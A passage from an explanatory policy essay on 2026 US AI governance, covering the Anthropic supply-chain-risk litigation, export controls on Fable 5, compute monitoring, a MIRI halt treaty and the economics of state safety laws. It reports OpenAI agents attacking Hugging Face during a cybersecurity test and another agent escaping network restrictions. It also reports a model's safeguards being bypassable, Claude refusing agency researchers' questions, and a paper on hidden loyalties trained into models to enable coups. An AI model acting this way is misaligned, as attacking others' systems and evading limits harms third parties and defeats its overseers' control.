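FIRE, EFF, the Cato Institute and two other organisations, which usually oppose AI regulation, filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, EFF's Noble and McSherry (2026) called the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst.

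### The designation that survived

*National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) reports that Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic and vacated the designation. Michael nevertheless announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The Pentagon had also used a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

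On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by 2–1. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read any ambiguity in the act in the government's favour because national security was involved. In the majority's view, a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm. It cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought the act required malicious intent.

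The refusals apparently occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin also looked at that episode. She found that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem, and she saw no sign that it had acted maliciously or even carelessly.

The ruling put contractors at legal risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create that risk for everyone who builds federal products on Claude. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

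Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), the think tank that defends age checks for chatbots, gave the best argument for the Pentagon. In AFPI's response to Lin's ruling, he said a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but it doesn't justify stopping a contractor from using Claude to write its payroll software.

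### How the June export controls came about

Senior officials spent a day privately trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had told the White House that users could bypass the model's safeguards. When persuasion failed, the government imposed export controls that took the model offline in June. The controls covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

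The government lifted the controls after negotiating with Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols and releases for future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Each promise may be sensible, but Anthropic made them while its best products were off the market. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, said extensive safety testing wasn't a bad idea but he disliked "the government picking the customers".

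There may have been a real danger. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Mythos was very good at finding weaknesses in software, so a reliable way around those safeguards would have mattered. Nobody has shown that officials were punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon three months earlier, but outsiders couldn't rule that out because the government published neither its evidence nor its reasons.

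In Techdirt's *export controls* archive, Mike Masnick notes that investors who had warned that Biden would shut down powerful AI models were cheerful when Trump did it.

### When is a voluntary agreement jawboning?

Officials may try to persuade a company to suppress speech, but they may not threaten it. The leading case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA said that New York's insurance regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that such a threat, if proved, would violate the First Amendment. Lin relied on the case when she ruled for Anthropic.

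Ordinary users have a harder time in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, social media users whose posts had been removed sued the Biden administration for pressing the companies to take down content. The Court dismissed the suit because the users couldn't show that officials had caused particular removals. If officials privately persuaded a developer to make its chatbot avoid a subject, users would probably have the same trouble, and many would never learn that officials had stepped in.

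By October 2026 Michael was also a senior member of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. That month he publicly threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that don't cooperate, as The Information reported in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. According to the fullest account outside the original, South Korean broadcaster SBS's *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*, he gave the June controls as an example and said the government could also restrict foreign nationals' use of a company's software. He compared AI companies that ask for stricter rules to drunk drivers who want somebody else to stop the car.

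Michael may have been thinking only of genuine emergencies. He said the president would act urgently if a real problem arose, and he preferred that companies guard against corporate spying more vigilantly, rather than have the government take more control. But he also said he wouldn't let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models while the company's moral principles remained built into them. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying "you can't give models the control over humans". A company hearing this couldn't easily tell whether "cooperation" meant fixing a security hole or changing its model's values.

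The Cato Institute argues that voluntary agreements between the government and AI companies have become jawboning, or informal pressure to comply. Leading AI companies have signed non-binding commitments with the White House, but nobody has said which agency decides whether they have kept them or what counts as a failure. A company that declines to take part, or breaks a commitment, risks sanctions that officials haven't disclosed and could keep adding to. If officials never publish their reasons, Cato says, the company has nothing to challenge in court.

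Cato overstates this last point slightly, since Anthropic did challenge the Pentagon's actions in court, and the thin record helped it win before Judge Lin. In June, though, Anthropic negotiated, and its customers went without Fable 5 for more than two weeks, though a lawsuit could easily have taken longer.

The government may soon check companies more closely. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, describes independent audits whose results officials could verify and act on. Written standards for those audits would protect companies as well as the public.

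### A reason to reject safety laws, or to write them carefully?

None of these actions depended on an AI safety law, so defeating safety legislation wouldn't have protected Anthropic. The Pentagon used procurement statutes, and the Commerce Department used export controls. Repealing SB 53 would leave both sets of powers intact, and SB 53 doesn't let California switch off a model or forbid anyone to trade with its developer.

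Critics can answer that officials stretch whatever powers they have, so legislators shouldn't give them more. The D.C. Circuit's decision supports this argument, because Congress had written limits into the 2018 act. In October, 17 former national security officials described those limits in a brief asking the court to reconsider. They argued that a legitimate decision requires the agency to identify a specific threat, consider alternatives and document its reasoning before it acts, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Hegseth announced the result four days before he made his formal finding. The court still upheld the finding, and the officials said the ruling authorises governments "to punish any company that falls out of favor".

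The cases support carefully limiting safety law more than they support rejecting it, but they also show which limits are weak. Judges are reluctant to second-guess an official who says that something is dangerous. They can much more easily check whether the official published a standard beforehand, gave reasons and met a deadline. Who holds the power also matters. The Pentagon was both a customer in a contract dispute and the authority that could declare the other side a national security risk.

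The dispute was partly about limiting the state itself. The former officials warned that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes might lead to a designation. But a private company is an unreliable protector of the public's privacy, since it can change its mind or lose the contract to a rival with fewer objections. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress list high-risk government uses of AI and require the executive to get congressional approval before starting any of them. If the list included domestic surveillance, elected representatives would decide the question that Amodei and Michael tried to settle by email.

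### Monitoring chips rather than people

Researchers who want governments to track computing power have tried to design their proposals to address the fear of surveillance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, focuses on hardware because it has advantages that ideas and data lack: large data centres are easy to detect, regulators can count chips, suppliers can refuse to sell them, and very few companies make the best ones.

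A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, would occupy roughly 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days, far more computing than any hobbyist uses. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, use privacy-preserving methods, and review the thresholds regularly. They admit that careless monitoring could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

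In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check a data centre without reading everything in it. Each specialised chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep enough information about its declared training runs to prove that those records came from them. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for records that match no declared run. If one chip in every hundred had kept a record of a secret run, checking 300 chips would expose the run about 95 percent of the time. Shavit wanted the system to keep models and training data confidential and to exclude consumer devices, but he left several technical problems in the design unsolved.

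Even narrow monitoring can expose private information. A cloud company's customer list shows which newspapers, campaign groups and churches rent its machines. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show the police their guest registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A law that let officials inspect data centres' customer records would probably need a similar safeguard, unless courts treated data centres as a closely regulated industry.

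The United States already monitors some computing power, for reasons unrelated to runaway AI. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop China and other adversaries from using American chips remotely, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* reports that the rule requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and caps the computing power that Chinese companies may rent. To apply the cap, a data centre has to know who its customers are. Days after the rule was issued, Trump told foreign leaders that he opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

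The critics' better argument is that safety rules may have to cover more people over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If a dangerous model needs 30,000 chips today but only 300 in some later year, a rule with a 30,000-chip threshold will miss it unless regulators lower the threshold, which would bring universities and small businesses under the rule. If one gaming computer were ever enough, regulators would face what Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Supporters of monitoring see this prospect as a reason to act while the rule can still be narrow, whereas Thiel would probably see such a rule as the first step towards logging keystrokes.

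### Enforcing an international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders think that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, has drafted the most demanding version. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's Aaron Scher and his colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. That limit is a hundredth of SB 53's threshold and well below what GPT-4 probably took in 2023. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

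Sixteen chips cost perhaps half a million dollars, so the rule wouldn't affect home computers, but it would cover many university laboratories. The number is low because a small cluster can do as much computation as a large one if it runs for longer. At ordinary efficiency, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the cap, and a hidden cluster of 300 would need little more than three months.

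Countries in the coalition could also act against a state or company trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state had signed. They would normally start with measures such as sanctions, trade restrictions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. The draft requires such actions to be necessary and proportionate.

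Enforcing the treaty would be coercion, as the critics say, and some of it would fall on people whose governments never agreed to it. MIRI replies that an uncontrolled superintelligence would also kill people in countries that never agreed to build it. Governments already inspect nuclear facilities and sanction states that evade inspection, because of a danger most people consider real. Whether the treaty's terms are tolerable depends mainly on how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who agrees with MIRI about the risk may find them restrained, while someone who puts it at one in a thousand will object that two powerful governments are claiming the right to bomb a third country over its computers.

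The ban on dangerous research comes closest to what Byrne fears. The draft would outlaw work that brings superintelligence nearer or makes cheating easier to hide. Inspectors can count chips, but they can find banned research only by questioning researchers, encouraging whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. In the United States, the ban would be subject to the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that no international agreement can free the government from the Constitution. Scher accepts that there is a legal problem, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines it at length.

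### Power in the hands of whoever owns the AI

Safety researchers also reply that leaving AI unregulated could produce the tyranny that Thiel fears. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Dictators have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to run the country, and many regimes have fallen when those people refused. If AI systems can do their work, a dictator no longer needs their consent.

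The paper describes three routes to such a coup. A head of state could replace public employees with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army and the ministries later adopt. Or a small group could keep the best systems for itself and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy while everyone else relied on weaker ones. The remedies include independent audits for hidden loyalties, rules against AI systems helping with a coup, and wider sharing of powerful capabilities.

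All of this is a forecast, and nobody has yet seized a country this way. But it shows that "less government" and "less concentrated power" can be different goals. An essay on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) distinguishes a human dictator who uses AI from an AI that becomes the dictator, and treats both as problems of unchecked power that may need different kinds of governance. A company also has some unchecked power if no outsider may inspect its models, and companies can use the law against critics, as OpenAI did when it subpoenaed non-profits.

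The argument also counts against some safety proposals. Restricting frontier AI to a few licensed developers, or merging all developers into one national project, would give a would-be dictator fewer people to win over. Hadshar and Davidson had earlier argued against a single Western project for this reason. Disclosure and outside audits don't have that drawback, because they spread knowledge without reducing the number of developers.

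### Safeguards both sides can accept

Critics of state power and supporters of safety rules often ask for the same protections. The table lists some of these protections alongside problems from 2026.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Who has supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria for official action | Companies couldn't tell what standard Fable 5 had failed | Cato Institute; Mark and Scher |
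| Reasons recorded before the decision | Michael's memo came after two of the three actions it justified | The 17 former officials |
| A prompt appeal to a judge | Anthropic got Fable 5 back by private negotiation | Cato Institute; Mark and Scher |
| Powers limited to the riskiest systems or uses | Officials could turn security powers against a model they consider "too woke" | Cato Institute; Sastry and colleagues |
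| Regular review or an expiry date | Thresholds go out of date, and emergency powers outlast the emergency | Sastry and colleagues, for review |

An expiry date makes legislators vote on a power again after they have seen how officials use it. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government wider access to business records, with an expiry date. Legislators renewed the power several times, partly because they didn't know that the National Security Agency was using it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, and when the power next expired, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date worked only because Snowden had told the public about the collection, so an AI law with an expiry date would also need regular public reports on how officials had used its powers.

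An expiry date suits a testing requirement or an emergency order better than it suits a treaty to halt AI development, like MIRI's. If every country knew when the halt would end, each would have a reason to prepare in secret to resume development as soon as it did.

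## Do AI safety rules slow economic growth?

Legislators who care little about the First Amendment may still oppose a safety law because they think it will make the country poorer. That could happen in four ways. Companies might spend so much on compliance that they build less. They might release useful products late or not at all. Small firms might suffer more than large ones, leaving fewer competitors. Or American developers might fall behind Chinese ones.

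Economists have measured how Europe's data-protection law affected investment and competition, but nobody seems to have done the same for SB 53. So the economic argument over catastrophic-risk laws depends mostly on forecasts, comparisons with other laws and what the statutes require.

### What two companies would owe

A start-up with $50 million in yearly revenue has no obligations under California's SB 53 or Illinois's SB 315 if it uses another company's model or trains its own with fewer than 10^26 operations. Nearly all start-ups are in that position. Renting enough chips for a 10^26 run would cost about $144 million, assuming a price of $2 per H100 per hour. SB 53 is less clear about a start-up that modifies someone else's open-weight frontier model, because the statute counts the operations used in the original training run along with those used in later changes.

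If investors paid for such a run, the start-up would become a frontier developer. It would have to publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It would also have to give the employees who handle those risks a yearly notice of their rights, as Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. It would not need a safety framework. California couldn't fine it for breaking the reporting rules, because the penalty section, California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies only to large frontier developers.

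A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue must do all of this and also produce a safety framework, summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and, in Illinois from 2028, undergo a yearly outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) interprets the Illinois act as also delaying the framework requirement until 2028. In Illinois the developer must also pay a fee and keep a disclosure statement on file from 2027, with penalties of up to $1,000 a day for noncompliance, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

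The table shows the largest fines as a share of yearly revenue, for a developer just over the threshold and for one a hundred times larger. The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins. The last row shows the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, as introduced in July and described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Law and maximum fine | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $50 billion |
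|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| SB 315: $1 million for a first violation | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| SB 315: $3 million for a later violation | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| FRONTIER Act: $1 million per violation per day, for a violation lasting 30 days | 6% | 0.06% |

Several violations would add up, but state fines this small can't slow a company much, and they may not deter one much either. SB 1047 would have allowed larger fines. For a model that cost $100 million to train, a developer whose violation caused harm could have owed up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for a later violation.

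### How much does compliance cost?

Compliance would slow growth noticeably only if it took a meaningful share of the money and staff that developers would otherwise use to build things. The fights over SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act produced many predictions about this but no widely accepted estimate. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an article on the New York State Senate's website, calls the costs of regulation "relatively modest". It says two critics of state laws "don't even bother to estimate" those costs, but it gives no figure of its own.

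As a rough estimate, suppose a large developer assigned 20 people full time to frameworks, reports and audits, at $500,000 each. That would cost $10 million a year, a noticeable 2 percent of revenue for a company just over the threshold but 0.02 percent for one with $50 billion in revenue. Some of those people would be doing the work anyway, since the leading laboratories published safety frameworks before any law required them.

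Estimates of what the EU's AI Act will cost depend heavily on their assumptions. When the European Commission proposed the act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance might cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission was promoting its own law, so it had a reason to prefer low numbers.

That July the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank belonging to a foundation that takes money from technology companies, published a much higher estimate, saying the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. It said a small business deploying one high-risk system might pay up to €400,000.

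Part of that estimate came from a study for the Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies, which put the extra cost of a high-risk system at up to 17 percent. The study's researchers objected that the think tank behind the estimate had misused their work. The 17 percent applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements, and only to high-risk systems, which the researchers expected to be a small minority.

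We can't learn much about SB 53 from either estimate. The European figures mostly concern systems used in areas like hiring, credit and education, so they are a better guide to what Colorado's repealed law might have cost.

### Do useful products arrive later?

A safety rule delays a product if it makes the developer wait or deters the developer from releasing it. SB 53 requires a report when a model comes out but no waiting period. New York and Illinois require developers to have a disclosure statement on file, which could delay a developer who forgot to submit it.

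The longest government-caused delays in AI came from laws other than AI safety rules. Meta's AI assistant reached the European Union in March 2025, about a year and a half after its American launch, following a dispute with data-protection regulators over training data. Export controls took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks in June 2026.

The best evidence that regulation can prevent useful products comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data-protection law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and the number of new ones to fall by half. They reasoned that some of the missing apps would have become popular, since nobody can tell in advance which apps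 will succeed. They estimated that users lost about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

An app maker with two employees had to obey GDPR if it handled Europeans' personal data, whereas SB 53 would not cover such a company. The study therefore gives good reason to worry about a broad law on AI outputs, such as one requiring an age check for every chatbot, but only weak reason to worry about catastrophic-risk laws.

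A future law might require official approval before release, and then delay would matter much more. But a fixed wait doesn't build up from one model to the next. A developer that had to wait two weeks before each release would always be two weeks behind where it could have been, unless the wait also delayed its research.

### Do the rules protect large firms?

Writing a compliance plan costs a small company almost as much as it costs a large one, so it takes a bigger share of the small company's budget. A rule that applies to both can drive small companies out of the market or discourage people from investing in them.

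GDPR seems to have reduced investment in young technology companies in the EU. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared such investment in the EU and the United States. They found that after the law took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the average deal raised 39.6 percent less. These are short-run effects, and some investors may only have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

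*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, examines GDPR's effect on competition among the outside services that websites use, such as advertising and analytics. The study tracked more than 27,000 websites. In the week after GDPR took effect, they used 15 percent fewer of these services for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest providers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators were watching most closely.

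Unlike GDPR, the catastrophic-risk laws put the heaviest duties on the largest companies and no duties on most small ones. GDPR also allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $2 billion, or 2,000 times the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53.

The thresholds don't settle the matter permanently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now. Unless legislators raise the compute threshold, some of those models will come from smaller companies. The $500 million revenue threshold would still exempt those companies from the framework and audit requirements. But a growing company might be reluctant to exceed it, and if several developers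 stayed just below it, that would be better evidence of harm than the critics have now.

### Would China pull ahead?

MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, as saying America should "not regulate ourselves into falling behind China". Safety rules would have that effect only if they slowed American developers more than China's own rules slow Chinese ones, and if the difference were large compared with everything else that affects the race with China, such as chips, talent, electricity and money.

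No study has isolated the effect of state safety laws on the American lead in AI. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026, but SB 53 had been in force for only seven months by then and required no developer to slow down. Crowell & Moring note that the state laws also apply to foreign developers if people in those states can use their models, though California would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American office.

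The article on the New York State Senate's website replies that China has far more national regulation of AI than the United States and has kept catching up anyway. China does require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and be registered with the government before release, and its rules forbid answers that threaten the state. This shows that a country can regulate AI heavily and still advance quickly, though China's developers might have advanced faster without the rules.

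Chip sales probably matter more than either country's paperwork. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026. If those chips were about as powerful as the H100, they could supply 29 clusters, each able to complete a 10^26-operation training run in 100 days. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments to China. But it is odd for an administration to approve sales on that scale while warning that California's reporting rules will help China.

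The China argument is stronger against a rule that stops development. If the United States alone banned training runs above some size, Chinese developers could catch up while American ones waited. Supporters of a halt accept this, which is why MIRI's draft treaty would bind both countries.

### The patchwork argument

People in Washington who worry about the economy talk less about any single AI law than about having 50 different state laws. In November 2025, President Trump asked Congress for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). Two weeks later, the libertarian magazine Reason agreed in *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) that differing state laws threatened to slow the technology down.

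The largest figure in this debate is an estimate that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), makes it in the association's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). CFO Dive notes that CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

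Wagener attributes $39 billion of this to cheaper contractors. The government spends about $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. He says AI makes workers who use it 15 percent more productive and assumes uniform rules would increase its use by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a saving of 3 percent.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will make the American economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035. He adds up the yearly gains, about $3.2 trillion in total, and multiplies that by 17.3 percent, the usual federal share of national income.

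But Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, not of pre-emption. Wagener credits pre-emption with the whole gain, which assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years without pre-emption. His own assumption about contractors is far less extreme. If uniform rules increased the use of AI by 20 percent, which is itself a guess, and the economic gain grew in proportion, pre-emption would account for about a sixth of the gain, and the extra tax revenue would be about $94 billion.

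In another version of the analysis, Wagener puts the total saving at up to $269 billion, with more from contractors and much less from tax. Wagener's two estimates differ by more than a factor of two, so they shouldn't carry much weight in Congress.

CCIA also counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It warns that if states keep passing two or three such laws a year, each conflicting with others, AI adoption could "slow to a crawl". But its data stop on 10 July 2025, before California, New York or Illinois had enacted a catastrophic-risk law. Texas, North Dakota and Utah account for 32 of the 131 laws, and California for three. The count doesn't show how many of the laws conflict or how many bind private companies.

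The three catastrophic-risk laws mostly don't conflict. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier developers operate in all three states. A developer that reports an incident within Illinois's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. If every state copied California's law with small changes, developers would mostly send similar documents to more offices.

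Following the strictest rule doesn't work if one law requires what another forbids. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a good example that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave at a debate on 1 December 2026. Some online-safety laws make companies check users' ages, while others restrict collecting or keeping the personal information needed for the check. Schruers said that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses and might make some leave a state. This is a real cost of a patchwork, but it comes from output laws and privacy laws.

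### The push for one federal rule

The first attempt at pre-emption was a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped state regulation without replacing it. The Senate rejected it in July 2025. Hung (2026) argues in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the vote didn't end the pressure to move authority from the states to the federal government. Five months after the vote, Trump tried to shift that authority without Congress.

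President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 created the Justice Department's task force and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. A president can sue a state or withhold some grants but can't repeal its laws, as Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, pointed out within days. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission voted in July to seek comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's are pre-empted where they conflict with federal rules. EPIC says the commission has no authority to pre-empt them.

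The White House also pressed states directly. In February 2026 it wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate, saying it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

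On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in a legislative framework, to pre-empt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports pre-emption, welcomed the move to Congress, which it considers the proper place to decide the matter. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the White House also said clearly in the framework that Congress should not create a new federal regulator for AI.

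On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act, which was closer to a trade. It combined federal safety duties for frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models. In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but he judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the freeze would make the draft do more harm than good.

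The safety part became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with narrower pre-emption. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so it targeted SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI.

In exchange, developers would have to follow a stricter law than the ones it replaced. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending would have to let licensed outside organisations assess whether their safeguards are good enough. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the order against Fable 5, a suspension would have to come with stated grounds, expire within a fixed time and be open to appeal.

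The bill would also be stricter on some start-ups than California's SB 53 is. It counts a frontier developer as large if its revenue exceeds $50 million and it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, measured over three years. A well-funded start-up with $50 million in yearly revenue could therefore need a published framework and a yearly audit, neither of which SB 53 requires of it. This weakens the case for supporting the bill on the grounds that state laws burden small companies.

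The rewrite that Trahan outlined on 19 November would turn the pre-emption clause into a floor, leaving stricter state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether that would leave the industry with the same patchwork. It could, if states kept adding requirements. Butler answered at the December debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to go further. Only companies that mainly want one rule book, rather than weaker rules, could accept that.

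Trahan hadn't released the new text by the end of November, and Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless the House and Senate pass it first. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill would still need to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation.

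### Investment kept rising

Supporters of safety laws often reply that companies kept investing after California passed SB 53. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from the year before. That rules out the most alarming predictions, in which such a law would send the industry into decline.

The spending proves little else. Demand for AI was growing so fast that it would have hidden a modest loss. A company can build a data centre in Texas while obeying California's reporting rules, so the location of the spending doesn't show what the law costs. Some investors may also have expected Congress to pre-empt the state laws before they mattered. A useful study would compare companies just above and just below the thresholds, but so far there are too few such companies.

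### Accidents cost money too

An economic case against safety rules also has to count the cost of accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face when they were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to an investigation by METR. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

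In September another agent got past OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company paused more of its work. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. These delays lasted longer than anything SB 53 requires and affected the company's most valuable products.

A sceptic could say that the delays came from OpenAI's choice to pause, not from the accidents themselves. Some of the delays may have been excessive. But when an AI system attacks another company's computers, the victim bears much of the damage, and a developer that ignores that damage will spend too little on preventing it. Economists usually accept this as a reason for some regulation, whether through liability, safety standards or disclosure.

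Nobody has shown yet that the existing laws make accidents rarer. SB 53 had been in force for six months when the agents broke into Hugging Face. Published frameworks and incident reports may still help companies and legislators learn from such failures.

A safety law could be worth its cost even if it reduced risk only slightly. If five large developers each spent $10 million a year on compliance, the law would break even by reducing the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by five percentage points, or of a $100 billion accident by 0.05 points. A licensing system that delayed every new model by six months would cost far more, so it would have to prevent far more harm.

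## Is AI safety a billionaires' cause?

Many of the people who estimate how much harm a safety law would prevent work for organisations that depend on a few very rich donors. Critics claim that billionaires fund AI safety, that the field serves their interests, and that its warnings are therefore false. Grant records support the first claim, and the evidence for the second is mixed. Neither kind of evidence can show whether a specific warning is true, such as the warning that an AI model could help someone build a weapon.

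### Who pays

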